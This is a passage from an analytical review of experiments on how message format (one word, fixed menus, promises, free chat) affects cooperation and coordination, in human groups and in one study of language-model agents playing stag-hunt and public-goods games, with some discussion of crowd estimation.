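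The participants seem to have understood the messages. Burton, Loomes and Sefton asked some people for a complete plan, and by far the most common was to announce stag, hunt it if the other player also announced it, and otherwise hunt hare. Two people with this plan would always both hunt stag. Only 34 per cent of pairs did so with two-way messages, but behaviour varied a lot between sessions, so a few early failures may have been enough to discourage everyone in a session from hunting stag.

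### One word among language models

Madmoun and Lahlou ran the four-player stag hunt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* with four language models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. In each of three rounds, the agents chose between stag and hare, either with no messages or after each had broadcast one word. Messages raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7 per cent in groups with one of each model, and from 52.2 to 100 per cent in groups made up of two pairs from the same model families. The agents could send any word, and "stag" made up 73 per cent of the messages in cooperative rounds. Some agents first tried "together", "cooperate" or "hunt", but these worked less well, probably because they don't name one of the two choices.

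The models' lead over people is smaller when the comparison is limited to games with similar payoffs. A hare hunter in this game earns 3 points whatever the others choose, as in the game of Cooper and colleagues, so no agent had a reason to lie about hunting stag. In the human experiments that share this feature, two-way messages raised success from 0 to 91 per cent and from 2 to 70 per cent. The models did somewhat better than this with four players, who are harder to coordinate than two. Every agent also saw every word, which Ellingsen and Östling's model requires in larger groups, because if even one player sends no message, the others can't be sure what that player will do.

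Without messages, changing only the models in the group raised cooperation from 0 to 52.2 per cent, which suggests that the models' starting expectations matter a great deal. If the rate counts groups that caught the stag, one cautious model in every mixed group would be enough to keep it at zero, and the word may have had to change only that model's choice. Asking each agent before and after the messages how likely the others were to hunt stag would help to separate the effect of understanding the word better from that of starting with different expectations.

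The instructions also differed between conditions. Agents who could send messages were told that their goal was to send something that would help them coordinate with the others, and were asked which word would convince the others to coordinate. Agents without messages were not told this, so some of the gain may come from the suggestion that coordination was the aim. Researchers could test this with a control group that reads the same instructions and chooses a word that is never delivered.

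Madmoun and Lahlou reported no free-text condition, so their experiment measures the effect of allowing messages but not the effect of their form. Free text could have improved the mixed groups' result by at most 3.3 points.

They also tested one-word messages in a public goods game, the common-pot dilemma introduced earlier. Each of four agents received 20 tokens per round for ten rounds. The pot grew by a factor of 1.6 and was split equally, so each token contributed returned 0.4 to the giver. After seeing the contributions, agents could punish each other, paying 1 token for every 3 the target lost. Messages raised average contributions from 48 to 71 per cent of the tokens, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5.

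Madmoun and Lahlou say that agents who signalled cooperative intent became targets for exploitation and punishment. Exploitation alone can't lower the group's average payoff, because it only moves tokens from one agent to another. If the average contribution is *c*, the average payoff before punishment is 20 + 0.6*c* per round, or about 258 tokens over ten rounds without messages and 285 with them. Punishment must therefore have reduced the average payoff by about 73 tokens without messages and 158 with them. The messages produced more cooperation but also more than twice as much punishment, perhaps because an agent that announces cooperation and then gives less than the others looks worse than one that announced nothing.

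When the pot grew by a factor of 4 instead, so that contributing no longer reduced the giver's own payoff, messages raised contributions from 55 to 100 per cent and average payoffs from 457.9 to 480. Increases in both make sense, but the 480 figure is hard to reconcile with the stated rules, under which ten rounds of full contribution would pay each player 800 tokens before any punishment. Even so, a contribution rate is a poor measure of whether messages helped. This is not a problem in the stag hunt, where more cooperation and higher earnings nearly always go together.

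### Adding a reason

In *Restricted and free-form cheap-talk and the scope for efficient coordination*, Dugar and Shahriar (2018) compared stag-hunt games with no communication, with messages that could only state an intention, and with free-form messages. Free-form messages improved efficiency over no communication, but messages that could only state an intention did not. Most of the people who could write freely gave a reason for choosing the efficient action.

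The free text might have worked because people believe words that the sender chose, or because it let the sender give a reason. To test which, Dugar and Shahriar ran another condition in which the sender again picked from a fixed list, but the list now included a reason as well as an intention. This restricted format was as effective as free text, even though the players could not phrase anything themselves.

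In this experiment, coordination depended on what the messages said. Adding a reason to the menu of messages was enough, although the first three conditions alone would have suggested that players needed a chat window. Intention-only messages have succeeded in other stag hunts, so the result doesn't show that a reason is always necessary. A reason is more likely to matter when the payoffs leave a player with serious doubts even after hearing "stag".

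A player can also learn about the game from another player's reasons. In *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* (2025), 127 pairs of students played 40 rounds of an online stag hunt and had to work out the payoffs from the results. Coordination on the stag increased over the rounds only among pairs who could communicate. The experiment had just two conditions, so it can't show how much the students needed to say. But a player who doesn't yet know that both players earn more when both choose stag than when both choose hare has no basis for judging the announcement "stag". Adding a reason such as "we got more last time we both did this" would explain the announcement.

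### When keeping one's word is costly

A small change to the stag hunt can make a previously effective one-letter message nearly useless. In *An Experimental Study on the Effects of Communication, Credibility, and Clustering*, Charness, Feri and colleagues added a third choice to a stag hunt with payoffs exactly ten times those in the table above. The new table shows what a player earns.

| The player's choice | If the other chooses A | If the other chooses B | If the other chooses C |
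|---|---|---|---|
| A (hare) | 70 | 80 | 110 |
| B (stag) | 0 | 90 | 110 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Two players who both choose C earn the highest total, but each could then gain another 10 by switching to A or B. A is better than C whatever the other player does. The message "I will play C" is therefore not even self-committing, because both players have a reason to choose something else even when the receiver believes it.

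The experiment involved 432 people at the University of Cologne. In the network conditions, players were in groups of eight, each linked to four neighbours. In one type of network, some of a player's neighbours were also linked to each other, while in the other none were. Some groups had no messages, some could post only the letter A, B or C, and some had free chat. Players could exchange messages only with their neighbours, and groups that could communicate had 90 seconds to do so in each of 40 periods. Everyone then chose an action, and the computer paired each player at random with one of the four neighbours.

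| | No messages | Letters | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of C, neighbours linked | 8.7% | 13.2% | 92.5% |
| Choices of C, neighbours not linked | 9.5% | 15.2% | 99.1% |
| Average payoff, neighbours linked | 67.6 | 68.9 | 94.1 |
| Average payoff, neighbours not linked | 67.5 | 68.5 | 99.3 |

The presence effect on choices of C is about 5 points and the form effect about 80. Players could see their neighbours' letters and change their own throughout the 90 seconds, so an inability to reply explains little of the letters' failure. When Charness and colleagues removed C and left the ordinary stag hunt, letters worked well: choices of the efficient action B rose from just over 10 per cent without messages to 75 per cent. When C was available, people given letters hardly ever chose B, although this second-best outcome would still have paid them 90 each. They tried for C, failed, and then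 switched to the safe action.

Players with letters often announced C but then chose it only about a quarter of the time. With chat, players who announced C chose it in 90 per cent of cases in one network and almost all cases in the other. Charness and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which lying has a psychological cost that is higher for people who write their own message. An announcement becomes believable if this cost outweighs the gain from switching. They assumed the higher cost and did not measure it separately in the experiment.

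The content of the chats suggests another explanation. Players could use the letter C to state an intention, but not to explain why someone should give up 10 points to keep to it. In the first five periods of chat, about 44 per cent of messages appealed to the efficiency of everyone choosing C, while 17 per cent were promises. By the last ten periods, more than 70 per cent were small talk. Players still chose C in 97 per cent of the roughly 1,770 cases where their chat ended without naming any action. Groups evidently didn't need a new promise every period once they had agreed on what to do and why.

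Pairing each player with one known partner, instead of a random neighbour, raised choices of C with letters to 30.5 per cent, so some of the difficulty came from not knowing whose message would count. That still leaves a gap of more than 60 points between letters and chat in the networks. Free text changed both the available content and the sender's freedom to phrase it, so the experiment can't show which closed the gap. A letter menu with one added reason, like the one Dugar and Shahriar used, would have helped separate the two.

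### Honesty about private facts

Brandts and Cooper tried to separate the effect of what messages say from the effect of letting people write freely, in a game where senders also had a reason to hide information. Two agents each had an option from 1 to 5, and both lost heavily if their options differed. One always preferred that they match on a high number, and the other preferred a low number. The option with the highest total payoff changed from round to round, and only the agents knew which it was. Their manager earned the sum of their payoffs. For example, when option 1 was best, matching on 1 paid the agents 26 and 54, while matching on 3 paid them 32 each. The agent who would get 26 therefore had a reason to conceal that 1 was best.

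The experiment had 567 participants in fixed groups of three, and each group played 18 rounds. In some groups the agents chose their own options, and in others the manager chose for both after hearing from them. The table gives results for the last nine rounds. Always choosing 3 would have earned a total of about 71 per round, and always making the best choice would have earned 80.

| Who chose, and after what | Options matched | Total payoff |
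|---|---|---|
| Agents, no messages | 69.5% | 61.4 |
| Agents, fixed messages to each other | 77.8% | 65.7 |
| Agents, chat with each other | 97.5% | 72.2 |
| Manager, fixed reports from agents | 99.6% | 71.7 |
| Manager, chat with agents | 100% | 75.2 |

Among agents who chose for themselves, fixed messages added 4.3 points to the total, which was not statistically significant, and chat added another 6.5. Although the fixed format gave agents three rounds in which to propose an option for each of them, they reached an agreement in only 63 per cent of cases, compared with 79 per cent in chat. Chat helped them agree, but not always on the best option. In rounds where option 3 was not the best, they settled on it 41 per cent of the time and on the best option 36 per cent.

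Chat had a larger effect when the manager decided, and for a different reason. Agents who had to send a fixed report told the truth 58 per cent of the time, ranging from 88 per cent when the truth suited them best to 25 per cent when it suited them least. In chat, individual agents stated the truth a little under half the time and otherwise mostly didn't mention it. They lied outright in about 3 per cent of cases or fewer, even when the truth suited them least. Managers therefore usually had either one clear and accurate report or none.

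Part of chat's advantage came from managers' mistakes in using the fixed reports. When two fixed reports agreed, they were correct 98 per cent of the time, yet managers ignored them in 18 per cent of such cases. If the managers had followed matching reports and otherwise chosen 3, their average total over the 18 rounds would have been 73.1 instead of 70.8. With an instruction on how to read the reports, managers might have gained some of the benefit of chat without a change of format.

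Brandts and Cooper then added more options to the menu. Agents could send their reports at any time, decline to report, insist that they had told the truth, or point out that the other agent had lied. Managers could ask for a report and ask for it to be truthful. The larger menu did not improve performance, and it reduced lying less than half as much as chat did. Brandts and Cooper conclude that something about free-form communication itself makes people more honest.

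This seems to contradict Dugar and Shahriar, whose richer menu worked as well as free text. One difference is that the features Brandts and Cooper added were for requesting and checking reports, not for giving reasons to choose one option over another. Efficiency came up in 38 per cent of the managers' chats and fairness in 44 per cent, but neither topic had a statistically significant association with better decisions when the manager was in charge, whereas a truthful report did. A menu of reasons would therefore probably not have solved the managers' problem.

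The two results are compatible if the players faced different obstacles. In an ordinary stag hunt, players who trust the others don't need to give anything up, so a fixed message can work if it contains the right reassurance, and free text mainly lets players find that content themselves. An agent who reveals an unwelcome fact to a manager gives up money, and in that case the freedom to choose one's own words appears to matter in itself. People may find it harder to compose a lie than to click on one, and in conversation they can avoid lying by changing the subject, although players with the richer menu could also stay silent and still lied more. The network game with option C falls between these cases, since its players had no private facts but had a reason to break their word.

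## Social dilemmas: promises, numbers and conversation

In an ordinary stag hunt, a player who trusts the others to cooperate wants to cooperate too. Trust is not enough to secure cooperation in a social dilemma, because a player who is certain that everyone else will cooperate still earns more by defecting. Even so, talking raises cooperation among people, often by a lot, though whether it does can depend on the message format.

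### Why talk should change nothing

*Not Just Babble* (Bochet and Putterman, 2004) uses a standard public-goods game. Four players each receive 10 experimental dollars and decide, at the same time, how much to put into a group account. The experimenter multiplies the total by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each dollar contributed returns 40 cents to every player, including the contributor. The table shows what one player earns.

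| The player's choice | If the other three give everything | If the other three give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Give 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Give 0 | 22 | 10 |

All four players earn 16 dollars if everyone gives everything and 10 if nobody gives anything. But each player loses 6 dollars by giving everything, whatever the others do. If one player announces a contribution of 10 dollars, a listener who believes it expects to earn 4 dollars more, but would still lose 6 by contributing 10 as well. The announcement therefore gives a self-interested listener no reason to contribute, and a self-interested sender has no reason to carry it out.

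Playing the game ten times doesn't give anyone a reason to contribute if everyone knows when it ends. In the last period there is no future cooperation to protect, so nobody contributes. Contributing in the ninth period can't change that, so nobody contributes then either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

This argument assumes that all the players care only about money and that they all know this about each other. Talk can matter once either assumption fails. A player who would feel a broken promise as a loss of more than 6 dollars will keep a promise to give everything. Another player may have promised nothing but dislike taking advantage of people who contribute. If taking advantage of three full contributors feels like losing 8 dollars, the 22 in the table is worth only 14 to this player. The player then prefers to contribute when the others do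 and to withhold when they don't, which turns the dilemma into a stag hunt. If the others will either all contribute or all withhold, this player contributes when they estimate the chance that the others contribute at above 75 per cent (6 ÷ 8), and a message can help by raising that estimate.

### What the pooled studies can and can't tell

Daniel Balliet's meta-analysis, *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2009), combined 45 estimates of how much communication raises cooperation. The average effect was *d* = 1.01. The statistic *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals or groups typically vary. At that effect size, if people without messages gave an average of 8 tokens out of 20, with a standard deviation of 6, people with messages would give about 14. With bell-shaped distributions, the average person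 who could communicate would be more cooperative than about 84 per cent of those who couldn't.

The average effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, or 89 and 68 per cent on the same reading. The gap of 0.75 may not be due only to the difference between speech and writing, because the two figures come from different experiments, and people who meet in a room may also talk for longer, hear more replies and worry about meeting the others afterwards. "Written messages" can also mean either a single note or a live chat. A format can also look weaker merely because researchers tested it on a more varied group, since a gain of 4 tokens gives a *d* of 1 where the standard deviation is 4 but only 0.5 where it is 8.

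In *Institutions and cooperation*, Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024) later compared communication with other rules a group might adopt. Sanctions (rewards and punishments for behaviour) and communication raised cooperation the most. They found inconsistent evidence on group size and no association between cooperation and several other features, such as whether players decided in turn. A comparison of this kind still can't show which part of the communication raised cooperation.

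To compare message formats directly, an experimenter has to vary them within one game, as Bochet, Page and Putterman did in an earlier experiment that Bochet and Putterman summarise. Groups talked face to face, typed in an anonymous chat room, exchanged only numbers or had no messages. Chat produced only slightly less cooperation than face-to-face talk, and the difference was not statistically significant. Exchanging numbers produced no more cooperation on average than having no messages. In that game, being able to use words mattered more than whether the words were spoken or typed.

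### A number and a promise to give it

*Not Just Babble* looks more closely at why numerical messages failed. Its 68 groups of four students at Brown University played the game above for ten periods. In the groups with numerical messages, each player typed a possible contribution, saw the other three players' numbers and could then change their own for up to 90 seconds. Players could therefore respond to one another, but only with numbers.

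Players moved their numerical announcements towards those of the rest of the group, and people who announced more also contributed more. The three most cooperative groups with numbers contributed more than the three most cooperative groups without messages, but the three least cooperative groups with numbers contributed less than the three least cooperative groups without messages. These differences roughly cancelled out (*p* = 0.74 for the difference in average contributions).

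False announcements seem to explain the bad cases. For each dollar by which a group's contributions fell short of its announcements in the first four periods, average contributions in periods five to nine were 95 cents lower. This is only a correlation, and a group with several selfish members would probably both break its promises early and contribute less later anyway. Still, numerical announcements are convenient for free-riders, who can type 10 and then contribute less.

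Bochet and Putterman then added a second message. After exchanging numbers, each player could select the statement "I promise to contribute __ to the group account this period" or state that they did not wish to make a promise. The promise repeats the amount already announced, so any change in behaviour must come from the act of promising and not from extra information about the plan. There was reason to expect a change, because David Sally had found in an earlier review that cooperation was higher in experiments where the experimenter suggested making promises.

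In the ordinary game, promises made no significant difference to contributions compared with numbers alone (*p* = 0.65), although the paper's introduction reports an improvement. Promises worked better in a version where players could punish each other after seeing the contributions, paying 25 cents for every dollar they took away. In that version, groups with promises earned significantly more than groups with numbers alone (*p* = 0.023). They also contributed more, though the evidence for that was weaker (*p* = 0.087). Players punished broken promises more heavily than contributions that fell short of an announced number.

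The instructions may have weakened the promises. So that nobody mistook the promises for rules, the experimenters told players that the computer would let them enter a different amount from the one they had promised. This drew chuckles or raised eyebrows in every session. People who make promises spontaneously in a chat get no such reminder. Even so, the version with punishment suggests that a fixed sentence can be enough if the group can enforce it.

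### Yes, no and finer answers

Numerical messages are more likely to help when a joint project needs a minimum total contribution, because people then have something useful to tell each other. In *On the Limits of Cheap Talk for Public Good Provision*, Costa and Moreira (2012) gave two players 100 tokens each and offered them a project that cost 100 tokens. Each player privately learned how much the project was worth to them, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. If their contributions totaled less than 100, both lost what they had put in.

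Theory predicts that nobody will contribute if players can't send messages. If your partner gives 50 whenever the project is worth more than 50 to them, your own 50 completes it only half the time. Contributing is therefore worthwhile only if you value the project at 100 or more, and almost nobody does.

A "yes" or "no" message removes the risk. Players can say yes when their value is at least 50, and contribute 50 each only if both said yes. Both say yes in a quarter of pairs, but the project is worth building in half of all pairs, because the two values only need to add up to at least 100. For example, players who value it at 80 and 30 could split the cost 75 to 25 and both gain.

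More detailed messages would not help these missing projects go ahead. If admitting to a high value meant paying 75, a person with a high value would claim a lower one and hope to pay less. Costa and Moreira prove that, as long as players report their values honestly, no finite set of messages makes the project more likely to go ahead than a choice of yes or no does. Similarly, extra words were useless in Crawford and Sobel's budget example once the listener had reason to doubt them.

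In the experiment, 96 students played 25 rounds with changing partners. Some could not send messages, some could say whether they intended to contribute, and some could choose one of four ranges for their intended contribution. The table covers the last 20 rounds.

| | No messages | Yes or no | Four ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects completed | 19.4% | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| Tokens wasted per pair | 31.4 | 20.6 | 21.9 |
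| Earnings per pair | 173.6 | 184.1 | 185.1 |

The presence effect on earnings is 10.5 tokens, and the form effect is 1 token. Messages didn't help people build more projects, as the theory had predicted, but they did help people avoid wasting tokens on projects that were going to fail. The success rate was lower with yes and no messages than with four ranges, a difference that was barely significant by the usual test. That test treated repeated decisions by the same people as independent, and each condition had only two sessions of 16 people, so I wouldn't rely on this difference.

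In every condition, the average pair earned less than the 200 it would have had by ignoring the project and keeping its tokens. This is more striking than the differences between conditions. The yes-or-no plan described above would have raised the average to 212.5. The simplest language was enough to carry out that plan, but the students had no way to explain the plan to each other.

Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy (2015), in *How cheap talk enhances efficiency in threshold public goods games*, compared three message formats in groups of three. Each player privately knew what contributing would cost them, and everyone benefited if at least two contributed. The groups exchanged binary messages, messages from a larger set of numbers, or unrestricted text. Only text chat made the groups significantly more efficient, and with it they reached the highest efficiency that theory allows for any form of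 communication in this game.

Suppose that the three members' costs of contributing are 10, 20 and 60. The group does best if only the first two contribute, because a third contribution wastes 60 and a single contribution achieves nothing. Members could identify the pair with the lowest costs by exchanging numbers, but each has a reason to overstate their own cost. In a chat, they can also say who will contribute this time, object and confirm the arrangement. Chat differs from the numerical messages in vocabulary, length and the chance to reply, so the comparison shows that the form of communication has an effect, but not which of these differences caused it.

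### One person writes, three people read

*Leading by Words* (Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser, 2009) kept free-text messages but removed replies. Groups of four German students played a public-goods game with 25 tokens each and the same return as at Brown, 40 cents on the dollar. The computer randomly picked one member as the communicator, who had up to four minutes to write to the other three. They could not reply, so the group could not exchange promises.

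Without messages, average contributions started at 57 per cent of the tokens and fell to 19 per cent by the tenth period. When the communicator could write before every period, contributions started at 90 per cent and were still 85 per cent in the ninth. When the communicator could write only once, before the first period, the figures were 90 and 83 per cent. The difference between one message and ten was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.32), though with 18 groups in each condition the study could have missed a modest difference.

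In this experiment, a single text from one person kept contributions high for nine periods, whereas the Brown students spent up to 90 seconds per period adjusting their numbers and gained nothing on average. The two experiments took place in different laboratories, so the caution about comparing studies applies, but the contrast is so large that the amount of communication seems unlikely to be what matters.

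Nearly all the communicators proposed a specific contribution in their first message and stressed that everyone should do the same. Many also calculated what each member would earn, but hardly any made promises of their own. Among the groups with a single message, every group whose average contribution stayed at the maximum through the first nine periods had received a proposal of full contribution, an appeal to act alike and a calculation of the payoffs. The groups that failed to cooperate fully had mostly received messages without the proposal of full contribution or the calculation.

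Koukoumelis and colleagues did not assign these arguments at random, so communicators who worked out the numbers may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. But the pattern fits Dugar and Shahriar's earlier finding that a reason chosen from a fixed menu could substitute for free text in a stag hunt. Giving every group the same prepared message would be an easy way to test this here too.

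Communication failed to sustain cooperation in one group whose communicator cheated. The communicator proposed an amount and then gave less. The group recovered and contributed everything for three periods, but contributions collapsed after the communicator tried to free-ride again.

Self-interest could explain contributions in the repeated game, since a player who cares only about money might contribute early to keep the others contributing, and then stop. So Koukoumelis and colleagues also ran the game just once, with 32 people in each condition, so that nobody could profit from a good reputation. The average contribution was 6.9 tokens without a message and 14.6 with one. This version had only eight groups per condition, however, and members of the same group had all read the same text.

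### Writing a promise and picking one

If free text works through its content, people should do as well by picking a good message someone else wrote as by writing their own. A buyer-seller experiment in Shanghai, published in 2024, tested this with 354 participants over ten rounds. The buyer first paid a high or low price, and the seller then delivered high or low quality. A high price followed by high quality gave each 100 tokens. If the seller delivered low quality after a high price, the seller earned 200 and the buyer lost 100. A low price and low quality gave each 50.

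The seller could send one message before the buyer chose a price. Depending on the condition, the message was a fixed promise ("If you pay a high price, I will choose high quality"), a fixed threat to answer a low price with low quality, one in the seller's own words, or one picked from ten that earlier sellers had written. Buyers knew which kind of message they were reading. Another group had no messages.

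The threat had no measurable effect. Buyer and seller cooperated in 15 per cent of cases with the threat and in 32 per cent with the fixed promise. Free text led to more cooperation than the fixed promise, but having sellers pick from other people's texts did not. The kinds of messages sellers picked don't explain this difference, because promises and appeals to honesty were about as common among the picked messages as among the original ones. The next table covers only the cases in which the seller made a promise.

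| How the seller made the promise | Buyer paid the high price | Seller delivered high quality |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 53.8% | 34.4% |
| Picked from other people's texts | 53.7% | 37.6% |
| Written by the seller | 68.1% | 52.3% |

Paying the high price is worthwhile for a buyer only if the chance of high quality is at least 75 per cent, since the alternative is a guaranteed 50 tokens. Dividing the rate of cooperation by the rate of high prices gives how often sellers delivered high quality when buyers paid the high price. This was about 76 per cent for promises in the seller's own words, 69 per cent for picked promises and at most 64 per cent for the fixed sentence. On average, paying the high price was therefore just about worthwhile when the seller had written the promise, but not in the other two cases.

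Cooperation was about 15 points higher when sellers wrote their own promises than when they picked them, but sellers' greater honesty explains only part of this gap. If buyers had trusted both kinds of promise equally often, the gap would have been only around a third as large. The rest arose because buyers were more willing to believe sellers who had composed their own messages.

This result is open to doubt for three reasons. The experimenters ran the condition with picked messages in November 2020, about a year after most of the others, because they first had to collect the texts. A random selection of ten messages may not have included the one a seller wanted to send. Sellers who wrote their own messages could also respond to what happened in earlier rounds, while those who picked had to use a stranger's wording. Even so, the experiment is the most direct evidence here that composing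 a message has an effect of its own. It also agrees with Brandts and Cooper's result that a larger menu did not make people as honest as chat did.

### When messages fail to help, or hurt

The message formats discussed so far had, at worst, no average benefit. In *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2011) found one that reduced cooperation in a game where messages might have been expected to be especially useful.

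Their participants, 180 people at Purdue University, played a two-player dilemma in economies of four, with new random pairs each period. Two cooperators earned 25 points each and two defectors 10 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 30 and the cooperator 5. Play had a 95 per cent chance of continuing after each period, so an economy lasted 20 periods on average and had no known last period.

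Even selfish players can sustain cooperation when the game has no known end. Everyone could see how many people in their economy had cooperated in the past, but not who. If all four agree to cooperate until someone defects, and to defect from then on, a player who always cooperates can expect 20 × 25 = 500 points. One who defects at once gets 30 points, then 10 in each of an expected 19 further periods, for a total of 220. The difficulty is getting four strangers to settle on this arrangement, and a public message seems like the obvious way to do it.

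In one condition, players could publicly suggest an action for themselves, for their partner and for everyone else before each period, or leave the suggestion at "not sure". In another, they did this every four periods and could revise their suggestions three times after seeing those of the others. Neither structured format raised cooperation above the level without messages. Most players who announced cooperation meant it, and people cooperated more when they saw more such announcements. But some players announced cooperation to deceive others and then defected, which made the honest messages less useful.

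The researchers then tried to turn the messages into commitments by letting players give up 1 point to take 10 points from anyone who didn't act as announced. Defecting after announcing cooperation gained only 5 points, so a player penalized for it lost more than they gained. Even so, players cooperated less than they did without communication.

A stronger promise may have done harm by making a neutral message more alarming. Someone who says "not sure" when pledges carry no penalty may simply not have bothered to make one, but when there is a penalty, the same person looks like they are avoiding a commitment, and others may prepare for the worst. This is a guess, and the comparison also has weaknesses. Each of these formats had only two sessions of 20 people, and both sessions without messages took place in 2005, more than a year before any of the others.

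In the Brown experiment, by contrast, promises worked best when players could punish. The two experiments differed in many other ways, too. The Brown players stayed in one group throughout the game and could punish low contributions as well as broken promises, so refusing to promise didn't protect anyone from punishment. In Camera and colleagues' design, only people who had committed themselves risked a penalty. Designers who want people to make promises should probably not limit the risk of punishment to those who make them.

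### Four explanations

Bochet and Putterman set out to test the commitment explanation, in which people say they will cooperate and then dislike breaking their word. This accounts for why the promise worked better than the threat in Shanghai, because a seller who threatens has not committed to doing anything costly. But commitment can't be the full explanation, since three of the four members of each group in *Leading by Words* contributed without having had a chance to promise anything.

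Guilt can also lead people to cooperate, but in different situations than a dislike of lying does. A person who hates lying will keep a promise whether or not anyone relied on it. Someone prone to guilt dislikes disappointing other people, and so may cooperate without having promised if others visibly expect it. The German readers might have felt guilty about letting down a communicator who had asked them to contribute. In the Shanghai experiment, a seller who cheated after making a promise both broke it and disappointed the buyer, so the results can't separate the two motives. Separating them would require replacing the person who received the promise with somebody who never heard it.

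A third route is group identity: talking may make four strangers feel like members of one group. If it does, the success of anonymous chat rooms suggests that they don't need to see or recognise each other. One experiment created artificial groups by assigning people colours. Communication raised cooperation but did not by itself reduce favouritism towards people's own colour. Mutual promises did reduce it, sometimes to nothing, because they had a larger effect between groups than within them. Promises would produce this pattern more naturally than a general feeling of togetherness would.

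Another explanation is that communication gives the group a shared understanding of the game. Someone has to notice that full contribution pays 16 instead of 10, say so and propose it, and the others have to see that everyone has read the same proposal. Players who can send only numbers can propose full contribution but can't explain the reason for it. This explanation fits the lasting effect of a single message in *Leading by Words* better than the others do, because players who understand the payoffs don't need to be reminded every period. Shared understanding doesn't give a selfish player a reason to contribute, but it works on people who are willing to cooperate if others do, by raising their estimate that the others will.

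In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) tried to measure how much reduced social distance, promises and "type recognition" each contribute to cooperation when people talk face to face. Type recognition is the ability to judge how cooperative the other person is and act accordingly. Communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and they attributed roughly 74 per cent of this, or about 41 points, to type recognition.

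That result suggests that much of the value of a conversation comes from what people reveal about themselves, not only from the plans or promises they make. A menu of messages removes most of this information, because a cooperator and a cheat click on the same sentence. This would also explain why the buyers in Shanghai trusted original texts more, although they may instead have thought that writers would feel more bound by their own words.

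I think the explanations apply to different people in the same group. For people who want to cooperate if others do, a proposal with a reason is enough. People tempted to cheat need a promise they would dislike breaking or a penalty they would notice. Everyone benefits from being able to tell the two kinds of people apart. Free conversation can do all of this at once, which may be why it is hard to replace with any single button.

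### Which of these causes could apply to language models

Madmoun and Lahlou's language models played a public-goods game with the same multiplier, group size and number of rounds as the Brown students' game. One-word messages raised the models' contributions but lowered their earnings through punishment. Among the students, promises went with higher earnings in the version with punishment. One difference is that a promise to give 8 dollars can be checked against the contribution, while "cooperate" doesn't specify an amount. An agent that gives 12 of its 20 tokens after sending "cooperate" may have kept its word by its own standard but cheated by the others' standards. Having the models choose their messages from a menu of amounts would be a simple way to test whether this ambiguity caused the punishment.

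Commitment is harder to demonstrate in a model than in a person. When an agent decides how much to contribute, its prompt usually includes the amount it announced earlier, and it may repeat that figure simply because it is there. Researchers could test this by delivering the promise to the other agents but removing it from the sender's prompt. If the sender then kept its promise less often, its earlier consistency would have depended on seeing the text. Adding a reminder of the promise under someone else's name would test whether it matters who made it.

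If a relevant message works better than the dummy text that Lorè and colleagues used as a control, it might do so by reminding the model of the task rather than by telling it about the other player. Comparing it with a message about the same game but addressed to a different group would help to distinguish these explanations.

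## Human groups estimating and voting: numbers, straw polls and discussion

People who estimate a quantity or vote on a fact have less reason to lie than the players in most of the games above, because they usually all want the right answer. Their messages help only if the group does better than it would by averaging or voting without talking, and can make the group's answer worse by spreading one person's mistake to everyone else.

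### Why an average beats its members

Suppose people guess how many sweets are in a jar that holds 1,000. They tend to guess too low: the average across the whole population is 900, and individual guesses vary around it with a standard deviation of 300. If *n* people guess independently, the typical error of their average (the square root of its expected squared error) is

√(100² + 300² ÷ *n*)

This comes to 316 for one person, 138 for ten people and 104 for a hundred. The second term shrinks as the group grows because high and low guesses cancel out. The first term stays because everyone shares the tendency to guess low, so adding people cannot bring the typical error below 100. Guesses also have to be independent to cancel out. If 99 people copy the first person's guess, the average of all hundred is no better than that one guess.

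A related identity, the diversity prediction theorem, holds for any set of estimates. As Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) explain in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

For example, if three people guess 60, 90 and 120 and the truth is 100, their average is 90, which has a squared error of 100. Their individual squared errors average 700, and the variance of their guesses is 600.

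Agreement makes a group's average less accurate only if it moves the average away from the truth, so the identity doesn't imply that a group should avoid agreeing. If each member moves halfway towards the average, the guesses become 75, 90 and 105. The variance falls to 150 and the members' average squared error falls to 250, but the group's average is still 90.

### Seeing only each other's numbers

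Lorenz and colleagues tested what happens when people see each other's estimates and nothing else. They split 144 students in Zurich into twelve sessions of twelve. Each student answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between estimates, students saw nothing about the others' answers on two questions, the average of the group's latest estimates on another two, and every member's estimates on the remaining two. They earned money for estimates close to the truth but not for agreeing with each other.

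Estimates converged in both conditions with information, but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly. The estimates also shifted so that the truth lay closer to the edge of their range. In the example above, a second halfway move would give 82.5, 90 and 97.5. An outsider who consulted these three people would see close agreement and might rule out the correct answer of 100. Students who saw the others' estimates also became more confident than those who didn't.

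Lorenz and colleagues conclude that social influence undermines the wisdom of the crowd, but their data also allow a more favourable reading. If the variance falls and the error of the average stays the same, the members' own errors must have fallen on average. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, reanalysed the data using the distance between each estimate and the truth, and found that seeing other people's numbers had made estimates more accurate. The students' agreement was still a poor guide to how reliable the group was.

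The type of average also mattered. The first guesses about murders averaged 838, although the true number was 198, because a few people guessed far too high. The geometric mean, which gives huge guesses less weight, was 174. Students saw the ordinary mean, which across all the questions was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate only 21 per cent of the time. Seeing it still seems to have helped slightly, because most people had guessed too low and the inflated mean led them to raise their estimates. On a question where most people guess too high, the mean could mislead them.

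Showing people every estimate may not improve their accuracy much more than showing them the average. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) compared the two formats directly in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence and estimation accuracy* and found similar improvements in accuracy.

### Who sees whose number

The effect of sharing numbers also depends on who sees them. A simple model by the statistician Morris DeGroot assumes that people revise their estimates by taking a weighted average:

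new estimate = α × own estimate + (1 − α) × average of the estimates they can see

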